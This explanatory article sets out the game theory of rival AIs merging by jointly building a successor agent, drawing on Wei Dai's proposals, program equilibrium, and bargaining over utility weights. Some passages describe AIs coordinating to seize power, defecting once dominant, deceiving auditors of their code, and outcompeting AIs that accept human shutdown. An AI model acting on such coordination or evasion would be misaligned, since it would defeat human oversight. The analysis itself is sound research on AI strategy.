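# Jointly constructed successor agents: how rival AIs might merge by building a new agent and handing it their resources

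## The problem that building a joint successor is meant to solve

A jointly constructed successor agent is a new AI system that two or more existing AI systems, each with its own goals, design and build together and put in charge of everything they own. The idea comes from speculative writing about advanced AI. No AI systems have built one, and most of the writing on it is argument that uses tools from economics and game theory.

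In the simplest case, two AIs, A and B, have roughly equal power. A wants as much of the world's land as possible under forest, and B wants it under solar panels. Each controls computers, money and factories. They could fight over the land, or divide it and trade. They could also build a third AI whose goals, agreed between them, give some weight to forest and some to panels. They would watch each other throughout the building, then sign over their computers, money and factories to the new AI and switch themselves off. A and B are the parties to this merger, and the third AI is the successor. The handover is the last stage, when the parties transfer their resources and shut down.

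The word "merger" has two more familiar meanings in AI. Engineers merge models by averaging the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) of two neural networks, usually variants of one original model, hoping to get a single network with the skills of both. This involves no bargaining or transfer of property, and averaging the weights does not generally average any goals the networks have. AI companies also merge, which puts two sets of shareholders and staff under one management. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, one AI company folds into a rival, its shareholders receive 40 percent of the combined firm, and the rival's existing AI becomes the only flagship model. Two AIs in the same scenario also form something like a "corporate merger" by running hundreds of thousands of copies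 of both inside one organisation. Neither AI shuts down, and two months later they still claim separate shares of the universe, so they have formed an alliance rather than built a successor.

### Why a promise is not enough

Writers on the subject usually describe what an AI wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. When the outcome is uncertain, expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's number multiplied by that outcome's probability. If A rates a fully forested world at 100 and a bare one at 0, an even chance of either is worth 50 to A, and A would prefer a guaranteed outcome that it rates at 60. The description can fit an AI that stores no such rule, as long as its choices are consistent enough that an observer could predict them by assuming it maximizes expected utility.

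Each party also has a disagreement payoff, which is what it expects to get without a merger. The alternative might be war or years of peaceful trade. No party has a reason to accept a merger if it expects to get less from it, and a party with good prospects on its own can hold out for a larger share.

Rivals may fail to reach a deal even when fighting is wasteful. Wei Dai, the cryptographer who proposed the digital currency b-money, showed why in 2019 with an example about two countries, A and B. Suppose both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They would do better to roll a ten-sided die and give A the victory on nine of the ten faces, since the odds would be the same as in the war and each country would save $1 trillion.

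If the die lands on its tenth face, A loses the roll but still has its army and the same chance of winning a war, so it attacks. B therefore escapes conquest only if it wins both the roll and the war that follows, a chance of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Agreeing to the roll has raised B's probability of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99.

Dai's example doesn't specify what the prize is worth, so suppose the winner ends up with property worth $100 trillion and the loser with nothing.

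| What happens | A expects ($ trillion) | B expects ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| War at once | 89 | 9 |
| Die roll, and both sides honour it | 90 | 10 |
| Die roll, but A attacks if it loses | 98.9 | 0.9 |

B can also work out the third row, so it refuses to roll. They fight, and A gets 89 when it could have had 90. A is worse off because B can't trust it, and it would gladly bind itself to honour the roll if it could. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop it.

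Compensating B does not help either. In a second version of the example, B surrenders at once and A compensates it for the one-in-ten chance it gave up. But after the surrender, A controls everything B has, so A can take the compensation back.

People often handle such problems by relying on a court or another outsider strong enough to punish a cheat. Two AIs that are each stronger than everyone else would have no such outsider. In its commentary on the scenario, the AI Futures Project describes the best policy for each of two allied AIs as "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". Their alliance holds as long as neither can win alone, but they need another arrangement once one might become much stronger than the other.

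A joint successor would prevent the parties from cheating after the handover. If the agreement calls for a die roll, the successor would make the roll and carry out the result. It would hold all the armies, and neither original party would remain to attack after losing the roll. The parties could still cheat while building the successor or handing it their resources, so the danger moves to an earlier and much shorter period.

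### The "trade or merge?" argument

Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), which first put the proposal forward, starts from companies rather than war. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and both options have overheads. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of this but raises agency costs, the costs of getting people who act on your behalf to serve your aims instead of their own. Managers expand their own power, employees shirk, and the firm pays for supervisors and paperwork to keep both in check. These costs tend to grow with the size of the firm, which is one reason companies do not keep merging until only one is left.

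Dai assumed that trade between AIs would carry the same overheads as trade between companies, but that a merger of AIs would avoid the lasting agency costs. The parties would merge by building a new AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. This AI would have no private ambitions to keep in check, so the parties would need to verify its goals only once, during construction. Dai thought this much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. He tentatively concluded that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything.

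Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function, which would work as well as merging if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could enforce and verify the change. But this process might stop when only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Joint construction is attractive largely because the two sides do the checking themselves.

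The premise about trade is the least supported part of the argument, because Dai assumed that the overheads would stay the same. AIs might bargain faster than companies and keep better records, which would lower the overheads of trade and make merging less worthwhile. But companies have courts to enforce their contracts, and AIs with nobody above them would not, so their overheads could also be higher than ours. A merger also still requires bargaining. The parties have to settle how much weight each one's goals receive, and each has a motive to overstate its strength, though they avoid having to bargain again over every later deal. Dai accepted in 2009 that merging would not remove bargaining, and described the aim as getting rid of courts and leaving bargaining as a separate problem.

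The argument depends most on the premise that one check is enough, which is open to a serious objection. Owners of a company pay agency costs repeatedly because they keep auditing managers, dismissing some of them, and rewriting bonus schemes that reward the wrong thing. This is expensive, but it also corrects mistakes. A and B will have shut down, so no one will remain to notice and correct the successor if it gives B's goals a weight of 45 percent where the agreement said 50, or if it cares about something that only looked like solar panels during the tests. The agency cost would then return and last as long as the successor does.

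In the AI Futures Project scenario, three rival AIs jointly design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty and their own secret division of resources. They are fairly but not entirely certain that they have built the deal into its goals, and by then they can do little more to make sure.

We can use the figures from the war example to estimate how reliable the check would have to be. Suppose the successor gives A the equivalent of $90 trillion and B the equivalent of $10 trillion, the same as an honoured die roll, but has a probability *q* of completely ignoring a given party's goals. For A, merging is then worth 90 × (1 − *q*) trillion and war is worth 89 trillion, so A should merge only if *q* is below about 1.1 percent. For B, merging is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) trillion and war is worth 9 trillion, so B should merge if *q* is below 10 percent. The stronger party has to be more certain because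 it risks far more to gain the same $1 trillion.

If the war would cost each side $10 trillion, A's limit rises to about 11 percent. B's prospects in the war are then worth nothing, so it has little to lose by merging. So the worse the alternative to merging, the rougher the check on the successor can be. By contrast, two AIs that already trade peacefully would save only the overheads of trade by merging. If those are small, even a slight chance of a badly flawed successor is enough to make them decline.

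If the parties kept some means of correcting the successor later, whoever held that power could also use it to take the other side's share, and the commitment problem would return. Under Dai's argument, a singleton is therefore a possible outcome only among AIs that can verify a successor's goals to a very high standard, or whose alternatives are very bad.

### From a mailing list to published scenarios

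Wei Dai raised the idea on the SL4 mailing list in the summer of 2008. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a thread titled "prove your source code" on 14 July and another titled "trade or merge?" two days later. By September, Dai had found a difficulty, described in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In some cases, two AIs that both follow standard decision theory would refuse to merge into a third that also follows it, if the third maximised a weighted sum of their utilities.

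In July 2009 Dai posted the proposal on the online forum LessWrong and named the technique "secure joint construction", which means building a machine while all parties watch, so that each knows what program it runs. The new version adapted a suggestion by Tim Freeman, in which one AI shows another what program it follows by having a replacement for itself built under supervision. In Dai's version, both AIs hand their resources to the same replacement.

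Ten years later, Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) and described two consequences for people. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable machines, much as pensioners do in a foreign country, if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so efforts to preserve human law for their use would probably be futile. The second consequence was that an AI designed to let a human shut it down or alter it could seemingly not merge with one that lacked this feature, and might lose out to rivals that were free to merge. Both points depend on AIs being able to merge easily and reliably, which Dai considers likely but does not try to prove.

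A follow-up from June of that year, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, described another way to make coordination easier. Copies of one AI, all serving the same person, could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. Their goals would not conflict, so they would not need to merge.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) also questioned the premises. It objected that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so proposing that they merge them is not much better than saying that humans could merge theirs. It also compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. A fair reply to the first objection is that the parties can negotiate a compromise and build a successor that embodies it even if neither has its values written down as a formula. The second is harder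 to answer, because the whole argument depends on each party checking the successor, which it cannot do if it cannot read it.

More recently, the idea has appeared in detailed forecasts. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American and a Chinese superintelligence end their rivalry by designing a common replacement, and the AI Futures Project reused the idea in its 2026 scenario. *AI 2027* calls designing a superintelligence to carry out a compromise "impossible today", but predicts that it will become easy once people know how to give such a system the goals they intend. It expects that replacing the two AIs will still be tricky, because each side has to make sure that the other is really doing it.

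## The procedure, step by step, and a model of it as a game

Secure joint construction has four stages, each with its own assumptions.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain over a design | Both parties' goals, and what each expects without a deal | One program that both accept | The bargaining ends in agreement, and the parties can write that agreement as a program |
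| Build at a monitored site | The program, the hardware, and instruments from both sides | A machine that both parties know runs the program | Neither party can tamper with the work unseen |
| Transfer resources | Computers, money, factories and legal rights | A successor in control of all of them | Everything that matters can change hands, and each side can see whether the other has handed it over |
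| Shut down | Two parties that own nothing | One agent | No hidden copy of either party keeps running, and neither party minds its own replacement |

The last assumption is plausible for an AI like A, which wants forest and doesn't care whether it or a successor plants the trees. An AI that valued its own survival would count shutting down as a loss, and most people would count it as a very large one. The second stage also requires the parties to be close enough to watch the same site. When commenters raised these limits in 2009, Dai agreed and said the proposal assumed the necessary technology.

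### From proving a program to merging

The building stage comes from Tim Freeman's suggestion for how one AI could prove to another which program it runs. Suppose A tells B that it runs S, a program that always keeps its promises. A can send B a copy of S, but B can't tell whether A is running it.

In Freeman's procedure, A and B jointly monitor the building of a new machine, A′, and both see that it runs S. A then gives A′ everything it owns and shuts down. B now deals with a machine whose program it knows, because it watched the machine being built.

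In Dai's version, B also gives its resources to A′ and shuts down, and S becomes a program A and B have negotiated. If they each followed Freeman's procedure separately, there would instead be two replacements, each with its own resources and knowing the other's program.

A commenter argued that two separate replacements could achieve everything a merger could. But one side has to go first, and A′ should not bind itself to help B's side until B has a replacement too. The commenter suggested giving each replacement a commitment that takes effect only once the other exists. Dai accepted that this might work but found a single machine easier to reason about, since two would have to recognise each other reliably and stay in agreement.

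### The construction game

Another participant in these discussions asked Dai for a model precise enough to program. Dai replied with a game that has four steps:

1. Each party submits a program to a construction service.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct program. Two identical programs produce one machine, and two different programs produce two.
3. Each party either transfers its resources to the machine that runs its program or keeps them. If it transfers them, the machine makes that party's moves from then on.
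4. The machines, and any party that kept its resources, play an ordinary game.

Dai chose the prisoner's dilemma as the ordinary game. In it, each side either cooperates or defects without seeing what the other does. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without the construction service, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

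Now let both parties submit the following program, M. If both parties have transferred their resources, M cooperates on behalf of both. If only one has, M defects on its behalf. Both parties then transfer, and each gets 3. Suppose B follows this plan and A looks for something better:

- A could submit M but keep its resources. M then plays only for B, and defects. A gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates.
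- A could submit a different program, N, and transfer its resources to the machine that runs N. The service builds two machines, M again holds only B's resources and defects, and N can win at most 1 for A.
- A could submit N and keep its resources, which also leaves it facing a machine that defects, and so with at most 1.

A does worse each time, and the same is true of B. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

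The plan works because M checks who has transferred. If the parties submitted a simpler program that always cooperates, A could keep its resources, defect against the machine playing for B, and get 5. The table compares the two programs, assuming that any party keeping its resources defects. A's payoff comes first.

| What the parties do | Both submitted M | Both submitted "always cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
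| Both transfer | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A transfers | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Only B transfers | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Neither transfers | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With the simpler program, deciding whether to transfer is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Dai's general method for avoiding this was to have the successor act exactly as one party would have acted if only that party transfers, and carry out the joint plan only if both do. Transferring then can't make a party worse off, at least in a model that ignores who transfers first.

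The column for M also contains a second equilibrium. If B is going to keep its resources and defect, A gets 1 whether it transfers or not, so it has no reason to transfer. The same is true of B, so both can stay at 1. This equilibrium is fragile when an agent loses nothing by transferring. If A thinks that B will transfer with probability *p*, transferring is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while keeping its resources is worth 1. Even a slight chance that B will transfer therefore gives A a reason to transfer too.

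But transferring would probably lower a party's payoff somewhat. If it lowers A's by 0.5, perhaps because the successor might have a flaw, A should transfer only if it thinks B is more than 25 percent likely to do the same. Mutual distrust can then sustain itself. The parties can also get stuck earlier, for example if both submit programs that always defect. Nothing in the game leads them to choose M, so they have to agree on it in the bargaining stage beforehand.

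### Merging compared with reading each other's code

Dai conjectured that AIs could reach the same agreements through secure joint construction as they could by knowing each other's source code. AIs that knew each other's code would probably rewrite themselves to follow a shared decision procedure. They would then in effect have merged into a single machine spread over several places.

Before Dai made this conjecture, game theorists already had a model of players that read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for an equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can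 gain by submitting a different one. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) traces the program back to work from the 1980s.

This solution breaks easily. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds managed by AIs. Each AI may need code specific to its own fund's causes, so the two would fail the test for identical code even if both were willing to cooperate. Later programs don't require identical code. Some cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. Another cooperates 1 percent of the time whatever the opponent does, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. Two such programs won't simulate each other forever, because each simulation has a 1 percent chance of cooperating without starting another. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that always defects would average only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.04, against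 this program.

The construction game also depends on a test for identical code, since the service builds a shared machine only if the two submitted programs match. This test is much easier to pass because A and B can be completely different inside, as long as they submit the same text for the new machine, which they have just negotiated.

Two commenters on Dai's post worked out how far the conjecture holds for two parties. In their simplified merger, each party names a joint plan for both and a fallback move for itself. If the two plans match, both parties follow the plan. Otherwise, each plays its fallback. Any agreement that is stable in this merger game is also stable between programs that read each other, because a program can follow the plan if the other program matches and play the fallback if it doesn't.

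The limit on these agreements is each party's security value, the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the security value is 1, because a party that defects gets at least 1 and an opponent that also defects can stop it from getting more. No party would stay in an agreement that gave it less than its security value. If an agreement gives it at least that much, the other side can remove any gain from leaving by choosing a fallback that holds it to its security value.

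The commenters then corrected the result because it had overlooked mixed strategies, in which a player chooses its move at random with fixed probabilities. Programs that read each other can use mixed strategies to make both sides' moves depend on one shared random draw. Players in the simplified merger game could not do this.

In Dai's later example, a die roll that A wins nine times in ten would replace a war, and both sides must use the same roll. If each side drew its own random number to decide whether to claim victory, both would claim it 9 percent of the time, and neither would claim it another 9 percent of the time. To produce a shared result, each side's program can carry a number from 0 to 9 that its owner picked at random. The programs add the two numbers and keep the last digit. A wins if the digit is 0 to 8, and B wins if it is 9. As long as one party picks at random, every digit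 is equally likely, and the other party can't change the odds. Dai pointed out that this works only if the parties submit their numbers simultaneously or hide them with cryptography. Otherwise, the second to choose could pick a winning number.

The commenters fixed the merger game by allowing the joint plan to be a lottery over combinations of moves, and the successor can run this lottery itself. The two approaches then support the same outcomes, namely all that give each party at least its security value on average. Dai accepted the result and added that a separate transfer step would not change it, because the parties can program the successor to play the fallback if one of them fails to hand over its resources.

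This condition allows very unequal deals. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A and B could agree to a lottery with a two-thirds chance that A defects while B cooperates, and a one-third chance that both cooperate. On average, A would get about 4.33 and B exactly 1. B would gain nothing by leaving, so a successor could enforce this agreement just as well as one that gave each party 3. The result identifies the enforceable agreements, but the parties would still have to choose among them.

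### The assumption of an honest builder

Program M also resembles a mediator, which Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz studied in a 2009 paper. A mediator is a reliable agent that can play on behalf of anyone who authorises it. It can't force anyone to use it, but its moves can depend on who has signed up. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can promise to do as M does, cooperating for both players if both sign up and defecting for a player who signs up alone.

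The theory of mediators assumes that a trustworthy mediator already exists, but two rival AIs would have to build one. The construction game avoids this problem by assuming a service that always builds exactly what the submitted program specifies. That service is itself a trusted third party, which joint construction was supposed to make unnecessary. The game shows that the parties could enforce a deal if they could build the successor honestly, but it provides no evidence that they could.

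Watching a new machine being built may be easier than inspecting an existing one. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* lists several ways an AI could deceive an auditor who had access to its code. It could interfere with how its hardware keeps track of stored data, ignore the results of some of its computations, or gain spare computing time by using a faster algorithm than the auditor expects. The discussion suggests that building a successor in a neutral space, where both sides can observe closely, is much more feasible, but it gives no detailed method. It also remains uncertain whether the parties could trust what they saw there.

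### A successor that only enforces a treaty

The parties could instead agree on a treaty, build a machine whose only goal is to enforce it, and give the machine enough power to do so. Both parties would continue to exist and keep the rest of their resources. Consensus-1, the treaty enforcer in the AI Futures Project scenario, has this kind of role.

In the prisoner's dilemma, such an enforcer would let the parties make their own moves, then fine any that defected. A party that defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, so the fine has to be more than 2. If the enforcer catches only half of all defections, the fine has to be more than 4. Fines also work only if the enforcer can still collect them. If a single defection could give one party control of everything, including the enforcer, the enforcer would have to prevent that defection rather than punish it.

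The narrower machine has one clear advantage over a full successor. A and B still exist, so they could notice a fault in it, and they could design it to accept any correction they both approve. But they could also still cheat. Dai's 2008 argument for merging relied on a single check during construction, whereas an enforcer has to watch both AIs for as long as the treaty lasts, and they may become more capable in that time. It also has to be strong enough to restrain either of them, so a serious flaw in its goals could be almost as dangerous as one in a full successor.

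A weaker version would have no power to punish. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes an arbitrator that several AIs build together because they can't tell which of them intend to keep their promises. They pool their resources to make a much more capable system that examines each of them and judges whether their commitments are sincere. The system would probably have no other goals. If the builders have similar abilities, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. An AI with unusual preferences might accept an arbitrator more readily than an enforcer, because it would not have to submit to anyone's laws.

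The main drawback is the amount of resources an arbitrator might need. Leskelä points out that after years of effort, researchers had mostly failed to understand the nervous system of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. An arbitrator might therefore need to be vastly more capable than the AIs it examines, and it would have to keep growing as they did. The deals it made possible might not be worth those resources. Leskelä suggests that the arbitrator might be needed only for an early period, until the AIs had made their most valuable commitments.

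### Joint construction among other ways to commit

The arbitrator is one entry in Leskelä's taxonomy of ways for AIs to make credible commitments. Leskelä judges each approach by the range of agreements it can support, how much it depends on a particular AI design, and whether its costs are reasonable compared with its benefits. Joint construction does well on range, since a successor can carry out any agreement the parties know how to build into it, but less well on independence from a particular design.

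Leskelä places the merging of utility functions among the "classical approaches", together with program equilibrium. These approaches assume that AIs can read one another's designs, and merging also assumes that their goals take a compact form such as a utility function. Leskelä doubts that AIs trained in large, complex environments will be like this, and thinks they may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. More advanced AIs might later redesign themselves to be readable to make valuable deals possible. In that case, mergers would become feasible only after a period in which AIs were very capable but still unable to trust one another. Even a readable AI could have secretly changed something in its surroundings before anyone inspected it.

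A jointly built arbitrator or enforcer fits better under what Leskelä calls centralised collaborative approaches, which depend less on the parties being readable. The decentralised alternative is a network of trust. A might trust B because they share components, and B might trust C because they have dealt with each other before, so A and C could make agreements through B. But this requires a third AI that both sides trust, and two dominant rivals may not have one.

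Other approaches don't require a new agent with broad powers. A simple automatic device, such as one that launches missiles when its sensors detect an attack, can make a threat believable, but it can't carry out a complicated agreement. If the AIs deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to protect its reputation. Leskelä warns that this reason weakens as the stakes rise, because an AI that can eliminate its rival no longer needs the rival's trust.

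Leskelä also discusses strategic delegation, in which someone appoints an agent with different goals to act on their behalf. A company might appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in the market, so that rivals expect resistance even when it reduces profits. A joint successor is similar, except that it acts for two principals and outlives them both. Delegation helps only if the other side can verify the delegate's goals, and the goals of a delegate as complex as its principal may be just as hard to verify. As a remedy, Leskelä considers training the delegate for a single bargaining situation, using a procedure that the other side can observe in detail. This is close to secure joint construction for an AI made by training, but a successor that takes over everything A and B own would have to act in far more situations than the one they trained it for.

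## Choosing goals that both sides would accept

Being able to enforce an agreement doesn't tell A and B which agreement to make. Whatever goals they consider for the successor, each party has to expect at least its disagreement payoff, or it will stay out. Economists call this the participation constraint. If U is A's utility function and V is B's, it reads:

E_A(U) ≥ d_A and E_B(V) ≥ d_B

Here d_A is A's disagreement payoff, and E_A is an expected value under A's own probabilities. The symbols for B are defined the same way. Each party judges the design by its own goals and beliefs, so B's forecast that the successor would serve A well gives A no reason to accept the design if A thinks the forecast is wrong.

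Several designs may meet the constraint. The parties would want one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other design is better for one party without being worse for the other. In a podcast interview (Filan 2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a practical reason for this. Negotiators rarely know exactly the least the other side will accept. If A and B choose a plan that they could have improved for B without making it worse for A, it may fall just short of what B will accept, and B will walk out needlessly.

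### Adding the two utility functions

In the standard proposal, which Dai made in 2008, the successor maximises *w* × U + (1 − *w*) × V, where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose A rates a world by the square root of the share of land under forest, and B by the square root of the share under solar panels. A rates a world with a quarter of its land under forest at 0.5 and a fully forested one at 1, so the first acres matter most. If the successor gives both sides' goals equal weight, it devotes half the land to each use. If it puts two-thirds of the weight on A's goals, it devotes 80 percent of the land to forest.

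The usual argument for adding utilities, rather than combining them in some other way, comes from a paper on ethics by the economist John Harsanyi, *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick argued for their doctrine but took the summing for granted.

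The theorem applies to a group that wants one collective utility function, where the group and all its members maximize expected utility. The only other requirement is unanimity, meaning that if every member rates option *x* at least as high as option *y*, the collective function must do so too. According to Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the collective function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions plus a constant, with no negative weights. Unanimity is a reasonable requirement for a merger because neither party wants a successor that picks an option both of them consider worse.

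This result can be shown on a graph where each possible successor is a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The parties can choose between two designs at random, so every point on the straight line between two available points is also available, which makes the available region convex. The Pareto-optimal designs lie on its outer edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives a pair of weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum of the two utilities. Critch (2017) proves this in a few lines in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

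The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Critch points out that a successor that serves A and ignores B is also Pareto optimal, but B would never agree to it. Even "equal weights" has no fixed meaning, because utility has no natural unit. If A multiplies all its ratings by ten, its choices stay the same, but its goals count ten times as much in the sum.

### Setting the weights by bargaining

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution avoids the problem of units. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If A multiplies its ratings by ten, every product grows tenfold, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

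In the land example, suppose A expects 0.5 without a merger and B expects 0.2. The product of their gains is largest when 64 percent of the land is forest. A then gets 0.8, a gain of 0.3, and B gets 0.6, a gain of 0.4. The parties can work backwards from this division to find the weights that would make a successor choose it, which are 4/7 for A and 3/7 for B. The weights are inversely proportional to the gains because Nash's rule puts more weight on a further gain by the party that has gained less.

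This works because the square roots make the edge of the region curve, so that each pair of weights picks out a single division. If A and B valued every acre equally, the edge would be a straight line. Any weight on A above one half would give A all the land, and any weight below one half would give it all to B. At exactly one half, the successor would have no preference among divisions, so no weight would reliably produce 64 percent.

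### Paperclips and staples

Dai found a sharper example of the same problem within two months of proposing the weighted sum. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

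Suppose a successor with both AIs' resources could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.95 or the staple goal with probability 0.94, and that without a merger each AI has a 0.4 chance of success. A successor that maximises the unweighted sum of the two utilities always makes paperclips, because 0.95 is higher than 0.94. The staple maker expects 0 from this merger and 0.4 without it, so it refuses.

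Changing the weights only changes which AI refuses. The AIs could try to balance the weights so that the two goals tie, but the successor would then be indifferent, and any small news about the relative cost of staples would commit it entirely to one goal. They need a successor that gives each goal a fair chance, but a maximizer of expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes. Dai concluded that the two AIs might agree only to a successor that is "irrational" by the standard theory.

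The example depends on the parties knowing the success probabilities beforehand. If neither knew which item would be easier to make, each might see about an even chance that the successor would choose its goal, and both might accept the plain sum without a coin toss.

Later commenters on the example proposed using a real coin. The AIs hand over their power, then flip a coin that both trust to choose one of the two goals, and the successor pursues only that goal. With a fair coin, the paperclip maker expects 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, and the staple maker expects 0.47, both higher than 0.4. More generally, the parties can bargain over a probability distribution of weights and draw the actual weights from it.

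The repair also works when the AIs are unequally powerful. Dai wrote that each AI would need close to a 50 percent chance, which assumes that they are about equally powerful. Suppose that without a merger the paperclip maker would succeed with probability 0.6 and the staple maker with probability 0.2. The paperclip maker then accepts any lottery that picks its goal at least 63 percent of the time, and the staple maker accepts any lottery that picks the paperclip maker's goal at most 79 percent of the time. They can bargain over the range in between.

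The toss has to come after the handover, like the die roll in Dai's war example, because a loser that still owned its factories could refuse to give them up. The parties also have to build the successor so that it can't skip the toss, because maximizing a weighted sum gives it no reason to toss. Once it has drawn a goal, it can be an ordinary maximizer. Similarly, the machine in Critch's model draws a random number at the outset to choose one policy permanently. Critch also considers changing the utility functions very slightly so that a straight edge becomes curved. Ordinary weights could then select a particular outcome with only a tiny loss of utility.

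A lottery is a poor bargain, though, when dividing the resources can serve both parties' goals. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave it with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Both value every tenfold increase in their resources equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth only as much to each of them as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would guarantee each 5,000.

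A successor that tossed a coin for everything would give the parties nearly the same gamble as the contest and spare them only the losses from fighting it. A weighted sum does far better here because equal weights produce the equal split. Lotteries suit goals like the 60 percent thresholds, where an equal split would achieve neither side's goal.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Dai's other 2008 example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock and may try combinations the next day at $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination because they have different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. On its own, each expects 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, from trying its combination, which is more than 2, so both would try.

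In a note to the original proposal, Dai had specified that the successor would average the parties' priors as well as their utility functions. Such a successor gives each combination a probability of 0.45. It expects 0.45 × 3, or 1.35, from a try that requires giving up 2, so it leaves the lock alone. Dai's figure assumes that each AI gives the other's combination no chance. If each instead put its remaining 10 percent on the other's combination, the average would be 0.5 and a try would be worth 1.5, so the successor still wouldn't try. Both AIs can foresee that they would get 2 by merging and expect 2.7 otherwise, so both refuse.

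The AIs at the safe may still disagree after comparing notes, because they start from different priors. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that agents can't go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge between them, but his theorem applies only to agents who start from the same prior. When Filan raised the theorem, Critch replied that a common prior is also very unrealistic for people, who differ in genes and culture before they meet.

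Harsanyi's theorem also tacitly assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. For parties who disagree, Critch's 2017 paper derives a replacement rule, under which the successor should forecast A's utility using A's beliefs and B's utility using B's beliefs, then maximise the weighted sum of the two forecasts. This rule solves the problem in the lock example. If the contents go to whichever party's combination opens the safe, the successor tries both combinations, and each party expects the same 2.7 as before.

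Once the successor starts to learn, the rule can lead it to favour the side whose predictions prove right. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them rates no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

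A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is *r*, giving her the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore splits the cake if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3 and gives it all to one person otherwise, whatever the colour. At the two boundary values it could break ties by colour, but one person would still expect no more than 20.

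After each observation, the robot has to update the weights by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the robot saw. Suppose both start at 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. Bayes' rule uses the same arithmetic to update beliefs, but here it changes how much weight the robot gives each person's goals. In its account of Critch's work, *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* in effect treats the principals as betting their weights on the next observation.

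The cake example involves only one bet, but a successor would keep settling bets for as long as it ran. In the land example, suppose A and B start with equal weights and the successor divides the land afresh every year. A thinks each year has a 60 percent chance of being wet, and B thinks 40 percent. Every wet year then multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every dry year divides it by 1.5.

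| Wet years minus dry years | A's weight | Land under forest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 fewer | 0.16 | 4% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 more | 0.60 | 69% |
| 2 more | 0.69 | 84% |
| 4 more | 0.84 | 96% |

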